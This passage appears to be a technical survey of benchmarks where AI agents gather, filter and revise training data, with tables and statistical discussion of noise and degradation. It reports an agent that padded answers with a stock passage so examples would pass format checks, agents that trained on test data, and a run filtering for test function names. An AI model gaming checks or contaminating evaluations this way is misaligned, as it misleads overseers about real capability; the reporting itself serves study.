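| Data filtering | 30.9 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Data augmentation | 22.7 | 0.0 | 25.5 | 2.5 |
| Loss design | 13.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Reward design | 11.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

The agents mostly did better on data tasks than on algorithm tasks, which Wu and colleagues attribute to data tasks tolerating minor noise. In data construction, an agent can score fairly well just by finding data on the right topic, whereas a faulty loss can make training collapse. But GLM-4.5 did worse at filtering than at loss design, GPT-5 scored zero on augmentation, and every data score was far below 80. The agents may have earned partial credit because the tasks tolerate noise, so their scores don't show that they chose data well.

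Wu and colleagues turned off web search for the filtering tasks. GPT-5, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2 still scored below 10, so web noise did not cause their low scores.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 received a description of the reference method at the start. Its scores rose in loss design (from 13.0 to 22.7) and reward design (from 11.6 to 15.1), but fell in all three kinds of data task. Filtering went from 30.9 to 16.9, construction from 25.5 to 15.2 and augmentation from 22.7 to 1.0. According to Wu and colleagues, the agent tried to copy the method exactly and made small mistakes in its training and inference programs, which hurt its scores more than using its own simpler approach had. With 20 tasks spread over six areas, one failed task can change an area's average considerably.

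The records of individual runs show other faults. One agent started a job on one of a server's GPUs. Fifty-five steps later, it had apparently forgotten that job and launched a training run that needed all of the GPUs, and the one already in use ran out of memory. Another agent stopped a ten-hour training run because it seemed slow, although 21 hours remained.

A third agent had to add reasoning to a set of questions and answers. After failing to generate correct reasoning with a model, it wrote a program that put each known answer into a stock passage about identifying the key information and applying the relevant principles. The passage contained no reasoning about the question. These examples would pass a check of their format and answers, but a target model could learn from them only to recite the stock passage before answering.

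The four models in *InnovatorBench* are now more than a year old, and mistakes in carrying out the work have become much rarer. In experiments that Kang and colleagues published in June 2026, agents completed more than 500 rounds of selection, training and evaluation and caused fewer than 10 crashes. However, the researchers' harness ran the training, so the agents did not have to manage GPUs and had fewer chances to fail.

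### Balancing a mixture

When a training set has a fixed size, each example from one source takes the place of an example from another. In Kang and colleagues' main experiment, about 55 percent of the 665,000 examples in the pool come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and 3 percent come from TextVQA, which has questions about text in images. A random selection of 10,000 would contain about 5,470 examples from COCO and 330 from TextVQA. An agent trying to improve the target model's reading of signs and labels will take more from TextVQA, but this leaves fewer ordinary scenes in the training set.

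A filter also changes the mixture, even if the agent does not intend it to. If half the pool is arithmetic and half is proofs, a filter that keeps 80 percent of the arithmetic and 20 percent of the proofs will produce a set with four times as much arithmetic as proofs. The agent then has to rebalance the data, and there may be too few proofs left.

Five sources, mixed in steps of 10 percentage points, allow 1,001 mixtures, which is too many to try. RegMix instead trains small models on a sample of mixtures and fits a formula that predicts performance from the proportions of each source. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues tried it with 128 mixtures of 24 topics. The mixture it recommended did worse than a random one at all five model sizes on their unseen text, which again favoured random selection.

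A small change in proportions may have a large effect on one skill. In one of Kang and colleagues' runs, the agent replaced 400 of its 10,000 examples, taking fewer from one source of images containing text and more from another. The target model's score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images, fell from 34.7 to 28.7. In another round, the agent prioritized photographs paired with long conversations, and the MMMU score fell to 26.0. The agent concluded that it had removed the short multiple-choice questions that the skill depended on.

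That explanation is plausible, but each drop came from a single training run, and the agent changed its mind about the cause over the rounds. In a plan for its last round, it also wrote that the first drop was from 34.7 to 26.0, although its own log had the correct lower figure, 28.7. An agent that relies on such notes may base its next mixture on incorrect results.

### Choosing 10,000 examples from 665,000

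Kang and colleagues call their benchmark Curation-Bench. In the main experiment, the harness uses a fixed recipe to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on the agent's 10,000 examples. It then tests the model on eight benchmarks and shows the agent each score and their average, which is on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. Each agent had three sessions of ten rounds, and its result is the average of the best score from each session.

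| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 28.8 |
| 10,000 chosen at random | 31.9 |
| 10,000 from ARDS, a published method | 33.2 |
| 10,000 from ICONS, a published method | 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 |
| 10,000 chosen by Qwen3.5-397B | 33.2 |
| 10,000 chosen by Codex (GPT-5.4) | 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 33.7 |
| 100,000 chosen at random | 33.7 |
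| All 665,000 | 37.1 |

Training on the 10,000 examples Claude Code selected worked as well as training on 100,000 random ones. It produced 59 percent of the gain from training on the whole pool, compared with 37 percent for 10,000 random examples.

The comparison favors the agents in two ways. Their results are the best of ten attempts, while 31.9 is the average of ten random selections, the best of which scored 32.5. The versions of ICONS and ARDS were also weaker than they might have been, because Kang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples at random from the larger sets those methods had selected. But they also implemented a third method, LESS, which estimates how much each example would help with the target tests. It scored 33.6 and used as much computing as ten rounds of the agent's work.

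The advantage shrank with newer target models. Claude Code raised Qwen2-VL-2B from 48.1 with random data to 48.5, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 63.1 to 63.5.

The agents also explored few alternatives. A language model labelled each round by whether the agent had tried a new kind of data policy, such as moving from adjusting proportions to measuring how difficult each example was for the model. In the typical Claude Code run that Kang and colleagues describe, the agent did so in 2 of 10 rounds. The average for Claude Code was 27 percent of rounds.

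### Gains smaller than the noise

The rounds of that run were as follows.

| Round | Change to the data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Balance the sources, add text in images, drop examples without images | 33.06 |
| 2 | Prefer the longest answers | 32.88 |
| 3 | Put back 500 examples without images | 32.06 |
| 4 | Take 2,000 from each of five sources | 33.23 |
| 5 | Take more from two sources of questions about scenes | 32.56 |
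| 6 | Take 2,500 from COCO and 1,875 from each other source | 33.63 |
| 7 | Take 3,000 from COCO and 1,750 from each other source | 32.95 |
| 8 | Take 2,000 from COCO and more text in images | 33.70 |
| 9 | Take 1,500 from COCO | 33.02 |
| 10 | Take 2,000 from COCO and 2,250 from each of two other sources | 33.74 |

The agent kept the last mixture because it scored 0.04 points more than the one in round 8. But Kang and colleagues' random selections, all chosen in the same way, had scores with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the scores of the agent's mixtures varied as much, the difference between the scores of two equally good mixtures would have a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42, more than ten times the gain. To be reasonably confident of a true difference of 0.04, the agent would have to train about 450 models on each mixture.

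The average score over all ten rounds is a better guide because it includes the failures. It was 33.1, well above the 31.9 for random selection, so the agent's choices did help. However, the agent had already scored 33.06 in round 1, and the next nine rounds gave it more chances of a high score without raising its typical score. If all ten mixtures had been equally good, averaging 33.1, noise alone would have put the best score at about 33.5, so most of the apparent improvement after round 1 may be luck.

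In another run, the agent repeated a mixture that had scored 33.12 and changed only the random seed, which determines which examples a program draws. The score fell to 32.32, a direct measurement of this noise. The agent correctly noted that seeds cause variation, but then suggested trying seed 100 to see whether higher seeds give better selections. A Codex run spent 3 of its 10 rounds changing the seed.

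Training several models on each selection reduces the problem. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues trained four small models for every candidate program and averaged their scores, which halves the random variation from training. The four models shared one set of documents, though, so a lucky sample could still make a program look better than it was. Each training run took about ten minutes, which made four runs per program practical. An agent with ten hours and one-hour training runs could test only two mixtures this way.

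### Requiring agents to try other methods

Kang and colleagues tested whether four kinds of added guidance would make Claude Code explore more widely. Two were optional and offered either a list of possible strategies or summaries of research papers on data selection. In the third, the agent had to write down an observation and a hypothesis before each change. In the fourth, it had to adapt a published method in every round and try different categories of method before repeating one.

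| Guidance | Average of best scores | Highest score | Rounds with a new kind of policy | Shallow changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% | 47% |
| List of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% | 46% |
| Summaries of papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% | 37% |
| Written hypotheses | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% | 9% |
| Adapting published methods | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% | 0% |

With optional guidance, the agent mentioned more methods in its plans but mostly kept adjusting proportions. Written hypotheses made its reasons more specific but its results worse. Only requiring the agent to adapt published methods led to a much wider search, and this also produced the best single result. The average under this requirement, 34.0, is not clearly better than 33.7, because the best scores in the three sessions ranged from 32.6 to 34.9.

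In the most successful session, the first five adapted methods all did worse than random selection. The agent then measured the untrained target model's *loss* on 50,000 candidates. Loss measures how improbable the example's answer is under the model, averaged over the answer's tokens. The agent chose the 10,000 examples with the highest loss, and the score rose to 33.7. A high loss can mean that the model could learn from an example, but it can also mean that the answer is wrong or garbled. The agent therefore removed the 5 percent of candidates with the highest loss and selected again, which raised the score to 34.9.

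The rise from about 32 to 33.7 is several times the noise, and the further rise to 34.9 is probably too large to be noise alone. A score of 34.9 is also higher than the 34.5 that ICONS achieved with 100,000 examples. The agent put this policy together itself, although people had written the rule that made it look for one.

These results make context and noise a less likely explanation. The pool was fixed, so dead links and false pages could not have kept the agents from trying other methods. Kang and colleagues did not measure how full the agents' context windows were, but a lack of room is an unlikely cause because the agents that had to adapt published methods read more than the others and still explored more widely with the same model. Their reading included at least three summaries in each of four categories before they began. The agents without guidance could have used these methods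 but did not.

Their choice may have been reasonable. An agent with only ten rounds risks wasting half of them on unfamiliar methods, as happened in the best session, while a small change to a working mixture is unlikely to do much harm. Average results kept improving when Kang and colleagues extended the sessions from 10 to 50 rounds. Part of this would happen even without better policies, because the best of 50 noisy scores is usually higher than the best of 10.

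*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that makes exploration more organised by dividing the work among several agents with a shared record of earlier findings. One agent decides whether to start a new line of research, return to an old one or combine several. Another analyses each result without seeing the hypothesis, so it cannot just look for confirmation. The pool and the training recipe are again fixed, but Ding and colleagues hide some benchmarks from the agents until the end.

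In mathematics, the agents compared their strategies on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition. The share of problems that the target model solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 45.6 percent with the first strategies to 54.4 percent with the best. On the four hidden mathematics benchmarks, the selected data led to an average score of 65.6 percent, compared with 59.7 percent for a random selection. In programming, the average score on the hidden benchmarks rose from 32.4 to 35.1 percent.

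The agents therefore found strategies that worked beyond the test they were using. But a version that pursued three lines of research at once matched the single-line version on the 2024 AIME and scored almost two points lower on the hidden mathematics benchmarks. Some later improvements during the search also did not carry over to the hidden benchmarks. Curation-Bench could not have revealed this, because it reports the same scores its agents use to choose their data.

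## How the finished data degrades

According to premise 5, the data an agent delivers is poor. Some data is poor from the start, such as the solutions in *InnovatorBench* that all repeated one stock passage. *Quality drift* is a decline in quality while the agent is working. It can occur within a dataset, for example if an agent writes 20,000 records and the last thousand are worse than the first thousand, or between versions, if the agent revises the whole dataset several times and the last version trains a weaker target model than an earlier one.

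An agent can limit drift by stopping sooner or going back to an earlier version, but neither helps if the data was bad from the start.

### Records that repeat earlier ones

In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5-mini for a batch of five exam questions 200 times, clearing the conversation after each request. In the last 50 batches, 34 percent of the questions were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50 batches. The figure was 8.4 percent for creative writing prompts and 4 percent for ideas about sustainable packaging.

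The model starts each request with no record of what it wrote before, so it keeps returning to the questions it is most likely to write. Suppose it can write 1,000 different questions and picks each with equal probability. After n picks, the chance that the next question is new is

(1 − 1/1000)ⁿ,

which is 90 percent after 100 picks, 37 percent after 1,000 and 5 percent after 3,000. The model's behaviour never changes in this example. Its 3,000th question is as good as its first when read alone, but the dataset probably contains it already.

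The experiment's requests were identical and independent, so any two groups of 50 batches should overlap about as much as the first and last groups did. Each successive batch added less to the dataset, but this doesn't mean the model's writing got worse. An agent that checks quality by reading a few late records would find nothing wrong with them.

Lingo and Chhajer added a memory that rejects any item too similar to a stored one. This was guaranteed to reduce near-duplicates to zero, because the memory and the measurement used the same similarity threshold. Strict rejection can leave too little data. In one test on exam questions, a classifier trained on the 54 remaining examples had an F1 of 12.7 percent. With a looser threshold, 164 examples remained and F1 rose to 44.9 percent.

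Telling the model what it has already written helps. When each request listed recent ideas and neglected categories, the memory rejected 11.0 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's packaging ideas, down from 30.1 percent.

The number of records requested at once also affects how varied the data is. In *Invent a Dataset*, Singh, Djurisic and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write whole datasets from a short description. Asking for one record at a time produced almost no variety. The most varied data came from asking for as many records as would fit in one answer, probably because the model's context then included the records it had already written.

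A larger dataset needs more requests, however, and the model handles each one without access to the others. As the datasets grew from 2,000 to 20,000 records, variety fell by 15 percent for Claude Opus 5, 8 percent for GLM-5.3 and 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and rose by 0.4 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Singh and colleagues measured variety on samples of 2,000 records from each dataset, so size alone does not explain the decline. They work for Adaption, which sells a competing system, and report that variety rose by 7 percent in that system's datasets.

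Writing everything in one long answer carries a different risk, because the model can see its earlier text and may copy it. *POLARIS* (2026) reports that in a typical story by LongWriter-Zero-32B, a model trained for long writing, 58 percent of the non-empty lines were exact copies of earlier lines. Each repetition can make another more likely, much as earlier mistakes in the context lead to more mistakes.

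Repetition seems to have more than one mechanism. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared repetition that arose after ordinary text with repetition that the prompt had induced, and found different processes inside the model, so a fix for one may not work on the other. Models became less prone to loops as they grew and their training data improved, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) notes that severe loops have returned in models that reason at length.

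Long answers also tend to be worse in other ways. The best models in *LongWeave* (2025) scored nearly 60 percent on texts of 1,000 tokens and around 40 percent on texts of 8,000. Those models date from early 2025. A longer text has more requirements to satisfy, so the scores don't show that a model's writing declines steadily from beginning to end.

### Labels that depend on neighbouring records

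Agents also label and grade records, often putting many in one prompt to save money, and this does not necessarily make the labels worse. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested eight models on 3,962 tweets with expert labels. Six models stayed within two percentage points of their single-tweet accuracy in batches of up to 100. Two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more, partly because their answers were no longer in a readable format. Several models sorted tweets by topic more accurately in larger batches.

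A model's individual decisions can change even when its overall accuracy barely does. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gave five small open-weight models the same 2,000 items in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the batches changed 11 to 22 percent of decisions about harmful comments and students' answers, although overall agreement with human labels hardly changed. One model marked a correct student answer "correct" when judging it alone, "partial" in two batches and "correct" in a third.

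Xie and Alanwar explain this by assuming that the model gives each item a hidden score and compares it with a threshold. Let D be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the batch. If half of all scores lie above the threshold, two random batches lead to different decisions on a fraction

arccos(1 − D) / π

of the items. That is 4.5 percent if D is 1 percent, and 14 percent if D is 10 percent. A small influence on the scores therefore changes many decisions, mostly on borderline items. The changes go in both directions, so accuracy stays about the same.

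Reordering the neighbouring items changed 4 percent of the decisions about items in the first position, compared with roughly 10 to 12 percent in the other positions tested. The model decides on the first item before writing any other verdict. Both its earlier verdicts and the neighbouring texts affected later decisions. Models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6 to 15 percent of their decisions. Xie and Alanwar did not test frontier models.

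When an agent filters data this way, inconsistency is a bigger problem than decline. If the agent runs the same filter on the same records in a different order, it gets a partly different dataset. It may then attribute a change in the target model's score to a revision that had no effect.

### Damage that builds up through editing

When an agent repeatedly rewrites a file, errors in each version carry over to the next. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with edits that can be undone. In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by expense type, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger, so the researchers could measure damage without writing reference answers. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields.

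After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9 percent of the content, compared with 73.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.5 percent for GPT-5.4. The errors passed from one edit to the next in the document itself. Every edit took place in a new session, so a context full of old text can't explain the decline.

The last edits did less harm than the first. GPT-5.4's score fell by 5.7 points in the first pair of edits and by 0.6 in the tenth. Part of this slowdown may come from repeated edits, since content that is already gone cannot be lost again. The damage still accumulated, so the last version was the worst.

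A few bad rounds, in which the score fell by at least 10 points, caused about 80 percent of the total loss. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38 percent of runs had such a round within 20 edits. An agent could catch many of these failures by comparing each version with the previous one, because losses that large are easier to detect than a slow decline.

Larger documents degraded more. GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4 percent of documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 percent of documents of 10,000. Giving four OpenAI models basic tools to read and write files and run code lowered scores by an average of 6 points, partly because the models mostly rewrote the files themselves. Python code was the exception among the 52 fields, and 17 of the 19 models edited it without loss. Models are improving quickly. GPT-4o preserved 14.7 percent, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5 percent.

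A data-gathering agent can avoid much of this damage by leaving the original records alone and making every change with a program. The program then has to stay in good order through many revisions. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents repeatedly extended their own code, and its structure deteriorated in 77 percent of runs, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if it were as likely to improve as to deteriorate. Better instructions improved the initial code but did not stop the decline. These results concern the quality of the code, though, and messy code can still produce a correct dataset.

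Revising text can also make it worse. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had three older or smaller models translate a text, then repeatedly asked them, "Please translate again for a better version." Quality rose for two or three rounds, but after about five it levelled off, and in some languages it fell.

People then compared the best of 30 successive revisions with the best of 30 independent translations and found the revisions more fluent but less accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the original text has less influence as the context fills with earlier translations. Quality became steadier when they limited the context to a single earlier round, which supports that explanation. An agent that repeatedly rewrites worked solutions could also make them more readable but less faithful to the problem.

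### Revising a training set with feedback

An agent that trains the target model between revisions gets more feedback than a translator who is only asked for a better version. RSIBench-Data, a July 2026 benchmark by Meng and colleagues, tests how well agents use this feedback. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra. Each of the four ran once on each of six benchmarks, for 24 runs in total.

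Every run had a limit of 16 hours and $500 for training, and the target model was always Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. The agent chose the training data and a few permitted settings, and a fixed service trained the model from the base version each time. The agent saw each checkpoint's score and recorded attempts at the tasks, revised the data, and finally chose one checkpoint for an official evaluation. The table gives the official scores in percent.

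| Benchmark | Base model | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 12.0 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 | 42.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software) | 7.0 | 5.0 | 22.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 1.1 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 20.2 | 12.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 61.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
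| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 30.0 | 40.8 | 49.2 | 53.3 | 33.3 |

The chosen checkpoint beat the base model in 20 of the 24 settings. In 14 settings, the agent also improved on its first valid attempt. But in 23 settings, the agent continued after reaching its highest score. Its last attempt scored lower in 18 of those and only equalled the highest score in the other five.

In GPT-5.6 Sol's run on SWE-bench Pro, the agent began with records of successful software repairs, and the target model solved 3 of 100 tasks. The agent studied the failures and added examples of reviewing, checking and submitting changes. The next four scores were 4, 6, 6 and 8. It then tried artificial examples of finishing a task, and the score fell to 7. When it replaced them with real submissions from successful repairs, the score rose to 9, and the agent chose that checkpoint.

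Meng and colleagues identify four traits of stronger runs. One is behaviour-aligned data, meaning examples that show what the target model will have to do in the test. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, examples built around the final action led to a score of 39 percent, while two other versions of the data led to 8 and 9 percent.

In stronger runs, the agents also started with a correct idea of why the target model failed. On AIME, Sonnet 5's first eight attempts scored 15 percent or less, below the untrained model's 30 percent. A change of strategy then raised the score to 55 percent on the ninth. Agents in the stronger runs didn't rely only on a model's judgment to check their examples. For instance, they ran the code or kept only answers on which several solutions agreed. They also kept their best checkpoint when later ones did worse.

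These traits are associated with the runs' results but may not have caused them. Meng and colleagues looked for the traits in runs whose results they already knew, and training settings often changed along with the data.

### Whether the agents got worse

An agent's last attempt can only equal or fall short of its best score, because a last attempt that beat all the others would itself be the best. The calculation could therefore show only how many of the 23 last attempts equaled the best score and how many fell short, so the 78.26 percent doesn't establish that agents get worse as they go on.

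By chance alone, many runs would end below their best score. If all n attempts in a run were equally good and differed only through noise, the last would score highest with probability 1/n. The runs had between 2 and 15 valid attempts, with a median of 4.5, so the last attempt would be expected to score highest in about four to eight of the 24 settings. It did so in six, counting the five ties and the one run that stopped at its peak.

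Ties make that estimate rough, but comparing first and last attempts avoids the problem. If order made no difference, both would be the best or joint best about equally often. The first attempt was best in 10 of the 24 settings and the last in 6, a gap that could easily be luck. The agents also decided when to stop, which may have affected how the last attempt compared with the others.

Individual runs also suggest that a drop in score may not mean a revision failed. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkpoints solved 7, 14 and then 12. The second checkpoint solved 18 when the official evaluation ran it again on the same tasks, so the same model's score changed by twice as much as the drop from 14 to 12. Across the 12 settings in science, mathematics and command-line work, the two scores for the chosen checkpoint differed by 3.89 points on average.

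Sonnet 5's jump from 15 to 55 percent on AIME is far too large to be noise, so agents sometimes make real discoveries. The results contain no evidence that later revisions are generally worse than earlier ones, or that agents improve steadily. The lack of steady improvement is a serious weakness in agents that receive detailed feedback after every attempt.

A lower last score doesn't harm the delivered model if the agent keeps its best checkpoint. In all 12 of those settings, the agent chose a checkpoint with its highest observed score. The later attempts still cost money, and on Terminal-Bench the agents spent between $24 and $97 after reaching their highest score. That score may also be partly due to luck, as on Curation-Bench. Sonnet 5's best checkpoint on GPQA scored 64 percent during the search and 52 percent in the official evaluation.

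To separate drift from chance, researchers would have to train the target model several times on an early and a late version of the dataset, and test every checkpoint on questions the agent had never used. If one score has a standard deviation of σ, an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of d (at the usual 5 percent significance level) requires about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

training runs on each version. A model that solves 20 percent of 100 questions has a σ of at least 4 points, so 16 runs on each version would be enough to detect a difference of 4 points only if training itself added no noise. The median run in RSIBench-Data cost $62.51, or very roughly $14 per attempt, which puts the 32 runs at about $450.

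Such a test would detect drift but not its cause. A second agent could help identify the cause by making the same number of attempts, each in a fresh context without the earlier results. If the agent with a history did worse on its later attempts than the agent without one, the history would be the likely cause. Meng and colleagues ran each setting once and call for repeated trials.

In their side experiment, which offers a simpler control, an agent using Kimi K2.6 tried to improve the same model on SWE-bench Pro. The untrained model solved 33 percent of the tasks. The first scored checkpoint solved 8 percent, because the agent's conversion program had dropped the tool results from the training examples. With data that was both repaired and different, the score rose to 21 percent.

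The agent then trained on a single 39-token example for one step at a negligible learning rate, which should have left the model almost unchanged. That checkpoint scored 22 percent. The remaining gap to 33 percent may therefore have come from noise or from how the system ran trained checkpoints, and more work on the data might not have closed it.

### Tasks of the wrong difficulty

Data can be poor without any drift. In AutoDataBench, the September 2026 benchmark by Luo and colleagues, the agent delivers a single new task per run, so there are no later records or versions to compare. It has 45 minutes, an original task, and records of six attempts at that task by the target model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The benchmark uses 24 original tasks from software and command-line work, scientific computing and business software. The score is

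gate × difficulty × quality.

The gate is 1 if the new task has none of eight defects, such as a check that accepts wrong answers or a problem that just renames the original, and 0 otherwise. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the new task one to four times out of six, and 0 otherwise. The model learns nothing from a task it always solves, and a task it never solves does not show what needs to change.

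Quality depends on a list of behaviours that another model, Claude Opus 5, drew up from the target model's attempts at the original task. One behaviour was to settle a conflict between two sources by their dates, without reading whether one explicitly replaced the other. The agent never sees the list. If it has N entries and the new task brings about m of them, quality is

min(1, m / ⌈0.6N⌉),

so three out of five are enough for full marks. In the table, the gate column covers only tasks of suitable difficulty, and the quality column only those that also passed the gate.

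| Agent | Score (out of 100) | Suitable difficulty (%) | Passed the gate (%) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 18.4 | 21.3 | 90.0 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.7 | 21.3 | 100.0 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 13.9 | 14.6 | 100.0 | 0.952 |
| GLM-5.3 | 13.0 | 21.7 | 90.0 | 0.700 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 0.931 |

No agent reached 20 points out of 100, mainly because their tasks were not at the right difficulty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was writing tasks for itself, got the difficulty right most often, but 7 of its 12 tasks of suitable difficulty failed the gate. A task that stays close to the original is more likely to have a similar difficulty, but also to be a disguised copy.

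Six attempts measure difficulty only roughly, so luck decides some cases. A task that the target model solves half the time has an 87.5 percent chance of passing this test, while one that it solves 5 percent of the time has a 26 percent chance. But if an agent always produced tasks in the middle of the difficulty range, far more than 15 to 25 percent of them would pass, so most of the delivered tasks really were too easy or too hard.

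One successful case shows what the agents were aiming for. The original task was to find a customer's complaint in a set of emails and post a summary to a team's chat channel. The target model succeeded in all six attempts. Kimi K3 kept the email and chat tools but wrote a new task about a night's worth of system alerts. The target model had to list every critical incident still open at 7 a.m., and an incident reported in one email might have been closed in a later one. The target model succeeded in two of six attempts.

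Misjudged difficulty is a separate problem from noise or lost context. The agent started with a working task and an accurate record, and it did not have to collect a dataset from unreliable pages. It also made good use of what it had read, since quality among the surviving tasks was between 0.700 and 0.967. But difficulty depends on both the task and the target model. Even an agent with clean sources and a perfect memory would have to run a particular model to find out how often it solves a task, because this cannot be determined from the task's text.

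The agents could do this, but they often left it too late. Luo and colleagues report that the agents spent most of the session reading the record and had only a few minutes left for testing. Some ran the target model once, made a large change and delivered the new version without retesting it. A single success reveals little about a task's difficulty, because it is the most likely result whether the model solves the task 60 percent or 95 percent of the time. Others added a condition that made the task harder, then explained it in the instructions to be fair to the solver, which made the task easy again. On slow tasks, even a careful agent could not fit many trials into 45 minutes.

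When Luo and colleagues gave Kimi K3 180 minutes, its score rose from 18.4 to 54.1 points. The longer runs also used a higher reasoning setting, so the extra time may not explain the whole gain. The agent spent 3.4 times as much per run and produced about three times as many usable tasks, so the cost per usable task hardly changed, going from $11.88 to $12.62.

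## What agents achieve when they train a model on data they gathered

In PostTrainBench, the source of the mathematics example, the agent does everything from the first web search to the finished model. By contrast, agents in AutoDataBench write one task at a time, and in RSIBench-Data a fixed service does the training. PostTrainBench pairs four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with seven benchmarks, for 28 tasks. As in the mathematics example, the agent has ten hours, one GPU (an H100, a powerful chip), free access to the web and no data to start from. For results published in March 2026, Rank and colleagues ran most of the leading agents three times on every task and the others once.

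### How the score works

Rank and colleagues combine the seven results into a weighted average. They compare the untrained base models with the official *instruction-tuned* versions, which the models' developers have already post-trained to follow instructions. If gᵢ is the gap between the two on benchmark i, the weight of that benchmark is

wᵢ = (1/gᵢ) / (1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + … + 1/g₇).

On AIME 2025 the gap is 27.5 points and the weight is 0.23. On BFCL, a test of function calling (writing correctly formed requests to other software), the gap is 83.5 points and the weight is 0.07. Because the weight shrinks as the gap grows, closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds the same 6.2 points to the total. The formula therefore amounts to

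score = 7.5 + 43.6 × (average share of the gap closed),

where 7.5 is the score of the untrained models and 43.6 is the distance from there to the official models' 51.1.

The table gives the March results in percent, averaged over the four base models. In the column "Untrained, with examples", the prompt included a few solved examples, but the base models had no further training.

| Benchmark | Weight | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official |
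|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.23 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0.22 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy (medical conversations) | 0.18 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 0.11 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.09 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) | 0.09 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
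| BFCL (function calling) | 0.07 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Weighted score | | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March, trained models that scored three times as high as the untrained ones and closed 36 percent of the average gap. But adding a few examples to the prompt raised the untrained models' score to 18.1. The agent's lead over this prompting came entirely from the function-calling benchmark, and on the other six benchmarks taken together, its models did slightly worse than the untrained models with examples. The comparison is rough because the prompts with examples also used a different format.

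GPQA is a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score 25 percent. The untrained models scored far less, probably because many of their answers were not in the required format. Opus 4.6 raised their score to 25.5 percent, about the level of guessing, and this alone added 3.8 points to its weighted score. Function calling added about 5.5 more, so 60 percent of the total gain came from these two benchmarks.

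Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach a score of about 30 fairly easily, since a base model can get there by learning to follow instructions and format its answers. Almost any clean set of questions and answers teaches those habits. The March scores therefore suggest that agents could find usable data, but they are weaker evidence that agents could find good data.

### Where agents beat the official models

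In three cases, an agent's model did better than the official one. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on function calling, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91 percent on the same test, compared with 84 percent for the official model. On GPQA, an agent's version of Gemma-3-4B scored 33 percent and the official version scored 31, but the test has 448 questions, so a two-point gap could easily be chance.

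These are selected successes. On function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged only 30.8 percent across all its runs on the four base models. Agents sometimes broke the rules, for example by training on test data, and the penalty probably explains part of the low average.

The two function-calling wins are still impressive for ten hours on one GPU, but Google had trained a general-purpose model, while the agent needed only one skill and could sacrifice the others. Function calling also suits an agent that gathers public data, because the target model mainly has to learn an exact format and public datasets contain many examples of it. Showing the untrained models examples in the prompt hardly helped on this test, so the gains came from the training itself.

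### The run with 203,178 examples

Rank and colleagues' condensed record of one run, mentioned earlier, shows how hard it is to tell a data problem from other problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of completing Python functions. Before training, the model solved none of the 20 problems the agent tested it on. The agent found a public dataset of programming exercises, wrote a filter that looked for the names of more than 70 functions from the test, and started two passes of training on 203,178 examples.

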